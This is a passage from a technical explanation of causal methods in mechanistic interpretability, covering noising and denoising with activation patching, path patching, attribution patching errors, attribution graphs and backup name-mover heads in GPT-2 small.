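The first two terms measure how much the component matters when the rest of the network processes the original prompt. The last two subtract how much it matters when the rest processes the alternative. The interaction effect is −1 for P and for an input of the OR unit, and 1 for an input of the AND unit.

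In a transformer, information can always bypass a component through the residual stream and the other heads in the same layer. When we patch one head, everything that bypasses it keeps its values from the current prompt, so later components respond to a mixture of those values and the patched one.

The total difference between the prompts has three parts:

Y(a) − Y(a′) = denoising effect + bypass effect + interaction effect

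The bypass effect is Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′), the change in output from switching everything except the component to the original prompt. For an input of the OR unit, the sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that the noising effect contains an interaction and the denoising effect does not. This is correct when the alternative prompt is the baseline. If we exchange the two prompts, noising becomes denoising and the other effect is the one without the interaction. The algebra is therefore no reason to prefer denoising for explaining an output, and noising at least keeps the context in which the output occurred.

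The size of the interaction depends on how far the two prompts are apart and how sharply the network's response bends between them. Let δ_M be the difference between the component's two values, and δ_B the difference between the two values of everything that bypasses it. When all the quantities are single numbers and the output is a smooth function of them,

interaction effect = δ_M × average curvature × δ_B.

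Curvature here is the second derivative of the output, which measures how the effect of changing the component varies with the bypass. The average covers the region between the four runs. For vectors, a matrix of second derivatives replaces the single number. The proof applies the fundamental theorem of calculus twice, once along the change in the component and once along that in the bypass.

This formula gives the same interactions as before for the two units. An AND unit computes the product of its inputs, AB, whose second derivative with respect to A and B is 1. An OR unit computes A + B − AB, whose second derivative is −1. Both differences are 1, so the interactions are 1 and −1.

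The interaction is zero if the component or the bypass has the same value on both prompts. It is also zero if their effects add, which happens whenever the rest of the network is affine (linear plus a constant) between the four runs. These conditions apply even to functions with corners, such as ReLU.

Similar prompts should therefore produce small interactions, and the experiments largely support this. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 small by each effect and compared the rankings. On a task that involves matching verbs to singular or plural subjects, where the prompts differ by one word, the rank correlation was 0.996. On sentences like the one about Anna and Tom, it was 0.919 when the alternative swapped the names, but 0.509 when it replaced them all. In the larger GPT-2 medium, replacing all the names lowered the correlation to 0.15. Noising and denoising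 the heads could therefore lead to very different conclusions about the same model.

Researchers often test their methods on transformers compiled from short computer programs, because they know exactly what such a network computes. In 99 of 129 compiled networks, the interaction was practically zero for every component and pair of inputs, so a method that works on these networks may still fail on a trained one.

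### Pairs and larger groups

Interactions also occur between components that a researcher patches together. For two components, A and B,

effect of noising both = noising effect of A + noising effect of B + interaction of A and B.

For the OR unit this is 1 = 0 + 0 + 1, and for the AND unit it is 1 = 1 + 1 − 1. The signs are the reverse of those for a single component because this interaction measures how much A's effect increases when B has its *alternative* value.

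Three components have three pair interactions and one three-way interaction. In general, n components have 2ⁿ − n − 1 interactions. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and more than 10⁴³ groups of all sizes.

The larger interactions matter for finding joint causes. Suppose that noising five components together changes a yes-or-no output from 1 to 0, while noising any four or fewer of them leaves it at 1. Then each component's noising effect is 0, and so is every interaction among two, three or four of them. Only the five-way interaction is nonzero, so a researcher who tests these components one at a time or in pairs will find no effect.

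Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a mild case of redundancy in GPT-2 small's early MLP blocks. The task is to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. Replacing the output of one block, MLP1, with its average over prompts whose first year ended in 01 lowered the preference for correct numbers by 0.374. Doing the same to MLP2 lowered it by 0.517, and replacing both lowered it by 1.107. The separate effects add up to about 80% of the joint effect, so testing the blocks one at a time understates their importance but still detects them. We can't tell from these measurements whether MLP2 duplicated MLP1's contribution all along or contributed more after MLP1 was disabled.

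Interactions can also make a larger intervention less harmful than a smaller one. An earlier team had identified a circuit of 26 heads for completing sentences with the right name. Noising those 26 heads lowered the logit difference between the right and wrong names by 4.75 on average, but noising all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Noising the other 118 heads lowered the difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already noised. These heads support the right name in the first case and the wrong name in the second, so a single number can't describe their contribution.

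### Heads that change places in the ranking

The same 26 heads show how much the choice of direction matters for individual components. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of prompts and replaced all the names in the alternative prompt of each pair. The table gives average effects on the logit difference, with each head's rank among all 144 in brackets. L9H9 is head 9 in layer 9, counting from 0.

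| Head | Role | Denoising effect | Interaction effect | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | copies the right name to the output | 2.575 (1st) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12th) |
| L9H6 | copies the right name to the output | 1.085 (2nd) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142nd) |
| L5H5 | helps to detect the repeated name | 0.020 (19th) | 1.062 | 1.082 (2nd) |
| L8H6 | uses that information to suppress the repeated name | −0.021 (133rd) | 1.236 | 1.214 (1st) |
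| L10H7 | favours the wrong name | −1.614 (144th) | 0.365 | −1.249 (144th) |

L9H6 ranks second when heads are restored in the alternative run, but third from last when they are disabled in the original run. Both interventions on L9H6 increase the preference for the right name, so a researcher who used only noising (the disabling test) would conclude that this head harms performance. We would expect a negative interaction if other heads compensate for its removal, but the interaction does not identify those heads.

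L5H5 and L8H6 behave more like inputs to an AND unit. No name occurs twice in the alternative prompt, so restoring one of these heads alone provides little useful information to the later heads. Noising detects both heads easily. Each loses 0.503 of its noising effect after the other is noised, which is consistent with one head depending on information from the other.

A head can have a positive interaction without being an AND unit, as L10H7 does. Its interaction is positive because it does less harm in the original run than in the alternative, apparently because other heads oppose it. Heads with quite different roles can therefore have interactions of the same sign.

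The denoising effect also varied a lot across pairs of prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads, its standard deviation was larger than its average. A researcher who wants to explain one answer should therefore use the scores for that prompt.

### The case for patching

Patching components one at a time takes far fewer runs than searching through combinations of them. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) notes that exact patching requires one forward pass per component per prompt. In GPT-2 small, testing every head in both directions takes 288 patched runs per pair of prompts, plus two ordinary runs. Testing every pair of heads in one direction would take 10,296 patched runs.

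Patching's other advantage is that it measures the size of each effect. The earlier threshold unit had inputs of 3, 2, 1 and 1, but the degrees of responsibility were never proportional to them. If we noise each input to 0 and measure the change in the sum before the threshold, the effects are exactly 3, 2, 1 and 1.

Patching also detects the contribution of H = 9, which the modified definition left out. H has an effect of 9 on the output in both directions. The early component E has an effect of 10 because changing E also changes H. These effects add up to 19, but the output is only 10, so we can't treat them as shares of the output.

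Heimersheim and Nanda prefer continuous measures partly because a yes-or-no outcome can make one of many contributors look like the only one that matters, if it pushes the output over a threshold. But-for causes have the same problem. But the results of a continuous measure depend on its scale. Adding 2 to a token's logit may raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the other logits. Switching from logits to probabilities also changes the curvature and therefore the interaction effects, so two researchers could disagree about whether components interact just because they measured the output differently.

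Using both noising and denoising helps to explain how components work together. Chen and colleagues, who divided circuits into AND, OR and ADDER gates, propose that connections found only by noising belong to AND gates, those found only by denoising to OR gates, and those found by both to ADDER gates. This works for the simple units above, but they assume that each gate feeds directly into the output, and they give no guarantee for gates that feed into other gates.

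Patching in both directions is a good first test. A large effect in either direction is a reason to look more closely at a component, but small effects in both directions are much weaker evidence that the component played no part.

### Causes that both directions miss

Activation patching misses some causes because the two prompts are too similar. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues only swapped the names, the noising and denoising rankings nearly agreed, but the noising ranking left all four induction heads, the group that includes L5H5, out of the top 26. Both prompts repeat a name, so they differ little in what these heads detect. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend similar prompts for early exploration because such prompts isolate one difference at a time, but they also advise trying several kinds of alternative prompt.

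Activation patching can miss causes when a unit has a threshold, even if every component's value changes. Suppose a unit is on if at least two of its three inputs are on. All three are on in the original run and off in the alternative. Noising one input leaves two on, so the unit stays on. Denoising one input turns on only that one, so the unit stays off. Both effects are 0, and so is the interaction effect, so comparing the two directions doesn't reveal the problem. Yet any two of the inputs form a joint cause, so each input is part of a cause. The unit with eleven inputs and a threshold of six has the same problem. We could detect each input by measuring the sum before the threshold, but only if we already knew to measure it there.

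Whether patching is wrong to miss a cause can depend on the question. In the earlier network where S always cancels A, patching A has no effect in either direction, although A = 1 is a cause under the Halpern–Pearl definition. Patching is better for finding out whether A makes any difference overall, while the definition is more useful for finding out whether A contributes through one particular route.

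Finally, both directions can miss a component that is a cause by itself and contributes to the output in the ordinary way. Suppose the primary component needs a partner, Q, and the backup responds only if the pair fails:

- P = x and Q = x
- B = ReLU(x − 1.5 × min(P, Q))
- Y = min(P, Q) + B

With x = 1, the pair supplies the whole output and the backup B is 0. Noising P activates B, so Y stays at 1. Denoising P in the run with x = 0 does not change Y because Q is still 0. The noising, denoising and interaction effects are all 0. But if we hold B at 0 in the original run and then set P to 0, Y falls from 1 to 0. P = 1 is therefore a cause with the witness set {B}, and we can measure its effect only by holding B at 0 while we patch P.

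## Path patching and gradient attribution

A path effect is the change in the output when an altered value travels only along chosen routes. In the three-component network, P = x influences the output Y by two routes. It adds its value to Y directly, and it keeps the backup, B = ReLU(x − 1.5P), at 0. Holding B at 0 while changing P blocks the second route.

With x = 1, suppose we change P from 1 to 0 and choose which of the two equations receives the new value.

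| Routes that carry the new value | P in Y's equation | P in B's equation | B | Y | Change in Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| direct route only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| route through B only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| both | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Ordinary noising corresponds to the last row. It gives 0 because the two path effects cancel, not because P has no influence. (In this section a loss of output is negative, since all the effects are changes in Y.)

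### Routes and witness sets

The effect along the direct route is −1, the same as when we hold B at 0. The two match because holding a component fixed blocks every route through it. If we hold a witness set W at its actual values and change some component X, the change can travel along every route that avoids W but no others. We call the result the pinned effect of X, given W.

Condition AC2 of the Halpern–Pearl definition holds if there is a witness set W such that changing X along the paths that avoid W changes the outcome. If W is empty, the change affects every path, and the test is ordinary noising.

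However, witness sets cannot select every combination of routes. No component lies between P and Y on the direct route, so we can't block that route while leaving the route through B open. No witness set corresponds to the effect of +1 in the table.

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) solves this problem by switching the inputs of equations instead of holding variables constant. We choose a set of connections. In each equation, the inputs that arrive along chosen connections take their new values, and all other inputs keep their values from the original run. The path effect is the resulting change in the output.

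In his example, X influences Z, Z influences W, and W influences Y, but X also influences W directly, and Z influences Y directly. To isolate the effect along the path X → Z → W → Y, we use the original value of X in W's equation and the original value of Z in Y's equation. We can't hold Z or W constant, because both have to change for the effect to reach Y along this path.

*Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions* (2014) orders three kinds of intervention from least to most precise. Intervening on a component gives the same value to every later component that uses it, while intervening on its connections can give each of them a different value. Intervening on paths generalizes both, because it assigns values to entire paths.

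### Path patching step by step

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, turned this idea into a general test for neural networks:

1. Draw the network as a graph, with a node for each component and a connection wherever one component uses another's output.
2. Wherever several components use the same output, make a separate copy of everything that produces it for each of them. Continue back to the input, until every route has its own copy of the input.
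3. Divide the routes into important and unimportant ones.
4. Give the original input to the important routes and an alternative input to the others.
5. Run the expanded network and compare its output with the original.

For instance, a network with two layers and connections that skip each layer computes

y = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x.

Here x appears four times, once for each route. After the copying step we can write

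y = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀,

and changing only x₃ tests the route that passes through both layers.

Each additional block doubles the number of routes. GPT-2 small has 12 attention layers and 12 MLP blocks, so it has 2²⁴ (about 17 million) routes, even before we separate heads and token positions. Researchers don't need to run them one by one, because all the unimportant routes receive the same alternative input.

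*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which identified the circuit of 26 heads for completing sentences with the right name, introduced an earlier version of path patching. It measures the influence of one head, the sender, on one or more receivers. The researcher gives the sender its alternative value, holds every other head at its original value, and records what the receivers would compute. The researcher then runs the original prompt again, overwriting only the receivers with the recorded values. This excludes every route through another head, but the MLP blocks recompute, so a "direct" effect in this sense includes routes through them.

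Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used their general version of path patching to test a well-known explanation of how transformers repeat text. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", GPT-2 predicts "athan". According to the explanation, a head in an early layer marks each token with the token before it. A head in a later layer, called an induction head, then attends to a token marked with the current token and copies it.

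The researchers tested this on a small transformer with two attention layers and no MLP blocks. They scored each set of routes on a scale where 0% means it did no better than assuming that the induction heads don't matter, and 100% means it had the same loss as the original model on every example.

| Routes treated as important | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
| the explanation above | 28.2% |
| also routes through other early heads that pass on the token at their own position | 48.6% |
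| also matches of up to three tokens | 55.2% |
| also routes for repeating earlier tokens regardless of what came before them | 73.5% |

The simple explanation accounted for less than a third of what the induction heads did. If the researchers had not been able to intervene on individual paths, they could have confirmed that the right heads mattered but missed how much the explanation left out.

This test changes the *unimportant* routes, so it measures whether the important ones are sufficient. In an example from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, identical components decide an output by majority vote, and any majority of them gets a perfect score even if the rest were equally active. On a task where GPT-2 small continues a number followed by a hyphen, routes through eight of the 144 heads explained 98.0% of the behaviour, but this does not show that the other 136 were inactive. To apply AC2,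 we would instead give the alternative value to the routes we are interested in and see whether the outcome changes.

### A variable for every connection

We can make witness sets as precise as interventions on connections by adding a variable for each connection. In the three-component network, let D be the value that P sends to Y, and C the value that P sends to B:

- D = P and C = P
- B = ReLU(x − 1.5C)
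- Y = D + B

If we hold D at 1 and set P to 0, then Y = 1 + 1 = 2, which gives the +1 effect that we couldn't isolate before. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) uses an expanded graph of this kind to match path effects to ordinary interventions.

Pearl considered representing the influence of one variable on another as a separate variable, but called this "unnatural". It seems less unnatural in a neural network, where a program can easily give different later components different versions of a head's output. But a variable for each connection is not always enough. If two paths merge in one component and then separate, we may need to compute that component twice with different inputs, which the copying step in path patching allows.

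Adding these variables can change which components count as causes. In the earlier network with E = x, H = 9E and Y = E + H, H = 9 was not part of any cause of Y being at least 1. Now let D be E's direct contribution to Y, so Y = D + H. Setting only D to 0 gives Y = 9, and setting only H to 0 gives Y = 1, so Y is still at least 1 either way. Setting both to 0 gives Y = 0, so D = 1 and H = 9 form a joint cause.

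### When path effects don't add up

The two path effects in the three-component network add up to the total effect because Y is the sum of P and B. They no longer add up if a later component multiplies its inputs or saturates. Attention heads multiply their inputs, since they weight the information from each token by how much attention it receives.

Suppose changing an early component raises the attention weight on one token from 0.2 to 0.8 and the value at that token from 1 to 5. The head's output, the product of the two, then rises from 0.2 to 4.

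| What changes | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|
| weight only | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | +0.6 |
| information only | 0.2 × 5 = 1 | +0.8 |
| both | 0.8 × 5 = 4 | +3.8 |

The separate effects add up to only 1.4. The remaining 2.4 is the interaction effect, the product of the two changes (0.6 × 4).

Saturation also prevents the path effects from adding up to the total effect. If either of two routes is enough to produce the output, each has a path effect of 0, although switching off both removes the output.

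Pearl gives a relation that is exact even in nonlinear models. The total effect of a change equals its effect along one route minus the effect of undoing it along the other. In the attention example, raising the weight adds 0.6 to the output. Starting from the final state, lowering the information from 5 to 1 reduces the output by 3.2, so the total effect is 0.6 − (−3.2) = 3.8. In a linear model, undoing a change has exactly the opposite effect of making it, so adding the effects along the two routes also gives the total.

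*Personalizing Path-Specific Effects* (2017) defines direct and indirect effects so that they always sum to the total effect, by measuring the second after the first has happened. But the result then depends on the order, and the weight contributes 0.6 to the total if it changes first and 3.0 if it changes second. A statement such as "this route accounts for 16% of the effect" therefore has little meaning unless the order is natural or the routes' effects are additive.

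### What a gradient measures

Exact patching takes many runs, so researchers often use gradients instead. The gradient of the output with respect to a component is the rate at which the output changes for very small changes in the component's value. A single backward pass computes the gradients for every component. Multiplying a component's gradient by the intended change in its value estimates the effect on the output.

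In the three-component network with x = 1, the sum inside B is −0.5, so a small change in P leaves B at 0. The output then changes by the same amount as P, so the slope is 1. For a change in P from 1 to 0, the estimate is 1 × (−1) = −1. Patching actually gives 0, so the estimate is wrong for patching, but it equals the pinned effect with B held at 0.

The agreement depends on two features of this network that other networks may lack. First, B is on the flat part of its ReLU, so it contributes nothing to the slope, just as if we had held it constant. Second, with B constant, Y is a linear function of P, so the slope at P = 1 is the same down to P = 0.

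Integrated gradients replace the slope at one point with the average slope along the whole change. As P falls from 1 to 2/3, the slope is 1. Below 2/3, the backup becomes active and the slope is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The average is

1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × (−0.5) = 0,

so the estimated effect is 0, which is the result of patching. For a continuous function like this one, the average slope times the distance always equals the actual change. Integrated gradients therefore correct the error in the estimate of patching but lose the pinned effect.

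### Attribution patching and its variants

Attribution patching applies the simple gradient estimate to every component:

estimated effect = (alternative value − original value) × gradient in the original run.

If the component is a vector, we multiply the change in each coordinate by that coordinate's slope and add the results. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, reports that the method needs two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are. The method treats the network after the component as linear, so it misses any change in slope between the component's two values, such as when an inactive unit becomes active.

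Edge attribution patching does the same for connections, multiplying the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input. According to *Beyond Patching* (2026), even GPT-2 small has on the order of 10,000 connections, and exact patching would need a forward pass for each. But in the three-component network, edge attribution patching gives the connection from P to B a score of 0 because B's slope is 0, while the exact effect of changing P along this connection is +1. A search based on these scores would find the direct route and miss the backup.

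More generally, Li and Subramani note that the score is small wherever the gradient is close to 0 in the original run, regardless of how much the activation matters. The usual remedy, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several points on a straight line between the original and alternative inputs. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) places these points at the middle of each step instead of the end. With T steps, this makes the error in the average shrink in proportion to 1/T² instead of 1/T, without extra computation.

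This variant does not always converge to the result of patching. The ordinary integrated gradient for P changes P alone, while the variant changes the input, so all the components change together. As x falls from 1 to 0 in our network, P falls with it and B stays at 0. The slope is 1 at every intermediate point, so the estimate is −1 however many steps we take.

No gradient method reliably measures the pinned effect, as small changes to the network show. In each row below, x = 1 and P changes from 1 to 0.

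| Network | Patching P | Pinned effect (B held) | Gradient in the actual run | Gradient averaged over P | Gradient averaged over x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B = ReLU(x − 1.5P), Y = P + B | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| B = ReLU(x − 0.5P), Y = P + B | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B = ReLU(x − 1.5P), Y = min(1, 2P) + B | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

In the second network, the backup is already partly active when P = 1, so the gradient includes the backup's response and agrees with patching. In the third network, the direct route is saturated at P = 1, so the gradient is 0 even though removing P with B held fixed would remove the whole output. A researcher who wants the pinned effect has to hold B fixed explicitly.

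### How large the errors are

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared attribution patching with exact patching on 14 combinations of models and tasks. For each combination, it measured the average error of attribution patching on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The error was between 7.4% and 68.7%.

They also tested a correction that adds the next term of the Taylor series, which accounts for how the slope itself changes. For a change δ in the component, the corrected estimate is

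gradient × δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. It requires one additional backward pass. A more expensive version divides the change into several steps and applies the correction at each.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, completing names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, completing names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
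| Pythia-410M, recalling facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, completing names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | too expensive |
| Gemma-2-9B, recalling facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | too expensive |

The integrated gradients here change one head at a time, so with enough steps they should reproduce exact patching. The remaining 63.9% error on factual recall may be because the slope changes too abruptly for ten steps to capture, or because the two procedures differ in some other way. Either way, none of these methods is a safe replacement for patching on that task.

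Attribution patching can also rank individual components very differently from exact patching. In GPT-2, it underestimated the effect of a head that detects repeated names by a factor of 4.4. The head ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, so a researcher who used attribution patching to select the top 20 heads would have missed it.

The errors come mainly from the part of the network after the component. Zhang and Wang found that this part's curvature was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and that the two curvatures were almost uncorrelated. They propose a warning score that divides the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order estimate. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the components whose error exceeded 50%, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large.

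This warning would not work for the idle backup. Near P = 1, our network's output changes linearly with P, so the second-order term is 0 and so is the score. Zhang and Wang's analysis assumes smooth functions, which ReLU is not, but a smooth activation function is also nearly flat far enough below zero. Dividing the change into steps would reveal the backup, because some steps start after it has become active.

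Averaging over many prompts doesn't remove the errors either. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that a component's errors tend to recur across prompts of the same task, and that many components' errors on one prompt have the same sign. A few exact measurements can therefore be used to correct the remaining estimates. On a single prompt, this correction reduced the error by up to 26% compared with spending the same computing time on exactly measuring the components with the largest estimates. For average effects on factual prompts, it reduced the error by 75% to 79% compared with uncorrected averages.

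Gradient methods nevertheless do well in benchmarks. In *MIB*, attribution methods and methods that learn which components to keep were the best at finding circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions worked particularly well in a competition based on that benchmark.

These results are consistent with the large errors above. The benchmark measures how faithfully circuits of various sizes reproduce the model's behaviour, and a search can find a sufficient circuit without measuring each component's effect accurately. Zhang and Wang give the example of a method that changes how gradients pass through attention and normalisation in order to produce faithful circuits. On 12 of 13 tasks, it was significantly worse than plain attribution patching at estimating the effects of individual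 components.

### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs avoid much of the error by holding some of the nonlinear parts of the network constant. *Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 paper by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, replaces the MLP blocks with learned features. It then fixes the attention weights and the residual stream's normalisation factors at their values in the run being explained. With these constant, an attention head only mixes vectors in fixed proportions, so each feature's influence on the input of a later feature is linear, and the contributions to that input add up exactly.

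In AC2's terms, the frozen attention weights and scaling factors are a large witness set. A connection in the graph therefore represents a pinned effect, which can differ greatly from the effect of changing the feature and letting the whole network respond. In the attention example, freezing the weight at 0.2 gives an effect of 0.8, although the total effect is 3.8. If the early component had influenced only the attention weight, its connection would be missing from the graph, even if it was the reason the head attended to the right token.

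Inactive features contribute nothing, so an idle backup would not appear in the graph either. This helps identify what produced the output in one run, because a graph of the three-component network would show P and leave out B. But the graph would not show that removing P has no effect on the output.

The features are still nonlinear, because each activates only if its input is large enough. The graph gives the exact contributions to that input, but these don't determine which were needed to activate the feature. For example, the earlier threshold unit with inputs of 3, 2, 1 and 1 had the same contributions at every threshold, but its causes depended on the threshold. Zhang and Wang add that the nonlinearity of learned features is another source of error in gradient estimates, and leave the size of this error to future work.

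### Chains of causes

A component at the start of a chain of connections in a graph may not have caused the output at the end, even if every link in the chain is correct. Mueller illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker would not have ducked without the boulder and would not have survived without ducking, but would have survived if there had been no boulder.

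Let R = 1 if the boulder rolls, D = 1 if the hiker ducks, and L = 1 if the hiker lives. The equations are D = R, and L = 0 only if R = 1 and D = 0. Under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, R = 1 is not a cause of L = 1, because removing the boulder doesn't kill the hiker, even if we hold D at 1. Halpern and Pearl also note that causation is not transitive under their definitions, and that this problem arises whether or not they count absences as causes.

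However, there is a path effect along the chain. If the hiker's decision responds to the absence of the boulder while the boulder still arrives, the hiker fails to duck and dies. Adding a variable N for the connection from R to L, with N = 1 if the boulder reaches the place where the hiker was standing, makes this combination available as a witness. Holding N at 1 and setting R to 0 gives D = 0 and L = 0, so R = 1 is now a cause of the hiker's survival. The extra variable that made H = 9 part of a cause therefore has the drawback of also making the boulder a cause, through a witness in which a boulder arrives without having rolled down the mountain.

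Halpern, in *Sufficient Conditions for Causality to be Transitive*, examines when we can safely follow a chain. In Mueller's summary, the but-for test carries over from A to C through B if two conditions hold:

- For every value that B can take, some value of A produces it.
- Every route from A to C passes through B.

If C depends on B, some other value of B changes C. Under the first condition, we can produce this value by changing A. Under the second, A has no other route by which to cancel the effect. The boulder example violates the second condition because the boulder threatens the hiker directly and also causes the hiker to duck.

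A second, weaker set of conditions requires only that there are two values of A that produce particular values of B, and that the final outcomes differ once A's direct influence is included. The boulder example fails these conditions too, because the hiker survives both when there is a boulder and the hiker ducks, and when there is no boulder and the hiker doesn't duck.

Mueller argues that neural networks will rarely meet either set of conditions. Many neurons influence B together, so A alone usually can't determine B's value. Many paths also bypass B, and their number grows exponentially with the distance between layers. He suggests that chains would be transitive if B were the entire residual stream, since all the information has to pass through it.

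That satisfies the condition on routes but not necessarily the one on values. Suppose the stream consists of two numbers, and a head influences only the first while the output depends only on the second. The stream depends on the head, and the output depends on the stream, but the output does not depend on the head. A bottleneck therefore guarantees dependence only if the earlier component can also change the part of it that affects the output.

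Researchers who build a circuit only from components that measurably affect the final output may leave out the components that explain how an intermediate result came about. Mueller found an example in an earlier study of Pythia 70M, a small language model. The study had looked for the learned features that make the model predict "4" after a numbered list with items 1, 2 and 3. Its circuit contained an attention-layer feature for the next item in a sequence, but no connections leading into that feature.

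Mueller repeated the search using the activation of this succession feature as the outcome instead of the final prediction. This time he found a chain of features leading up to it. Features in the first layer detected particular numbers, features in the second detected sequences of numbers in any order, and features in the third detected increasing sequences. A parallel chain began with features that detected commas and led to features that detected only commas within lists of numbers. The search also found features for numbers in citations, which may reflect the prompts more than how the model counts.

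Including every local connection would soon make the graph too large to understand. Mueller recommends including some of them, using more varied prompts, and testing the resulting explanation on data that differs from the original prompts in controlled ways.

The example shows that the choice of outcome can leave a whole chain out of a circuit, but it doesn't show why the earlier features were missing from the first circuit. Effects along other routes may have cancelled their influence on the prediction, or that influence may have been too small to pass the cutoff. A researcher could distinguish these explanations by changing the number detectors and letting the change reach the prediction only through the succession feature.

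## Backup heads and averaging over witness sets

To find the effect of P in the three-component network, we had to hold the backup B at 0 while changing P. We knew which component to hold because we had written the equations. In a trained model, researchers have to search for the backups or average over many possible witness sets. They have tried both on GPT-2 small, which contains the best-studied case of preemption in a language model.

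### Name movers and their backups

The case comes from the sentences about Anna and Tom, a task researchers call indirect object identification because the right answer is the indirect object, the person who receives the drink. According to *Interpretability in the Wild*, once earlier heads have detected and suppressed the repeated name, three name-mover heads copy the other name to the output. Two of the three are L9H9 and L9H6, whose ranks changed so much between noising and denoising.

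When the researchers disabled all three name movers, the model could still do the task because other heads took over the copying. The researchers identified eight of these backup name movers.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much the backup heads compensate when the name movers are removed. In the intact model, the right name's logit was on average 2.57 higher than the wrong name's. Removing the three name movers lowered this margin only to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution to it rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

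Unlike B in our network, which is idle, the backups already contribute 0.57 when the name movers are working, so this case combines preemption with ordinary joint contribution.

Gong and colleagues also removed the name movers while freezing the eight backups at their original outputs, which is the AC2 test with the backups as the witness set. This lowered the margin by a further 0.57, to about 1.72, so the name movers' effect is about three times as large as it appears when the backups can respond. But the average margin is still positive, so the model would usually still prefer the right name. If the outcome is "the right name scores higher than the wrong one", this witness set doesn't show that the name movers caused it on a typical prompt. They may still be a cause with a larger witness set, or part of a larger cause.

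Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. McGrath and colleagues also saw it when they disabled whole attention layers. Gong and colleagues list several other mechanisms from earlier work. One is normalisation. A transformer rescales the residual stream before each component uses it, so removing a large output shrinks the stream, and the rescaling then enlarges whatever remains. In another mechanism, components that normally erase part of what earlier components wrote erase less when those components write less.

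Some self-repair comes from rescaling, which isn't preemption because it strengthens components that were already contributing. A preempted backup starts doing something it wasn't doing before.

### Removing the primary heads first

In the intact model, an idle backup can look the same as a component that does nothing. Gong and colleagues prove this with an example in which the output depends on q + (1 − q)b, where b is the backup's activation and q is 1 while the primary path works and 0 once that path is removed. While q = 1, b has no influence on the output, so its gradient and ablation effect are 0. An unconnected component with the same activation gives the same measurements, so no score based on these measurements can distinguish the two. Once q = 0, removing the backup changes the output, while removing the unconnected component still has no effect.

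Their method, conditional co-ablation, therefore tests each candidate head twice, with and without the primary heads:

growth = size of the head's effect without the primary heads − size of its effect with them.

In the three-component network, setting B to 0 has no effect while P = 1. After we set P to 0, B rises to 1, so setting B to 0 now lowers Y from 1 to 0. If a component is important in both conditions, its effects are large in both and mostly cancel when we subtract one from the other.

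The researchers measure the size of an effect as the variance of the change in logit across all tokens, weighting each token by its original probability. Raising every logit by the same amount therefore counts as no effect, which is right because the probabilities stay the same.

The comparison also removes the need to measure each interaction separately. With three primary heads, the change in a candidate's effect on the logits is the sum of seven interactions: three with a single primary head, three with a pair, and one with all three. Conditional co-ablation measures this sum with two patched runs per candidate and two shared runs, or 284 runs per prompt for the 141 candidates in GPT-2 small. With 48 prompts this took about six seconds, and the same procedure took six minutes on Llama-3.1-8B. However, the seven interactions can partly cancel, and their sum doesn't show which name mover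 a backup replaces.

The table shows how well the method ranks the eight known backups above other heads. It gives the probability that a known backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| What the score uses | Probability |
|---|---|
| effect of removing the head from the intact model | 0.603 |
| best gradient method on the intact model | 0.665 |
| effect of removing the head after the name movers | 0.758 |
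| growth between the two conditions | 0.941 |

The result depended on removing the name movers in particular. Sixteen other sets of three heads were at a similar depth and did similar damage when removed, but removing one of these sets instead lowered the probability to 0.40 on average. Rescaling does not explain the result either, because holding the normalisation factors constant raised the probability to 0.983.

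The labels favour this method somewhat, because the original team also found the backups by removing the name movers. The freezing test is more independent. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and then froze the eight heads with the most growth, which lowered the margin by a further 0.90. Freezing the known backups instead lowered it by 0.57, freezing the eight heads with the largest effects after the removal lowered it by only 0.03, and freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27, with a wide spread. The method therefore found heads that carry out much of the repair, including some not on the original list.

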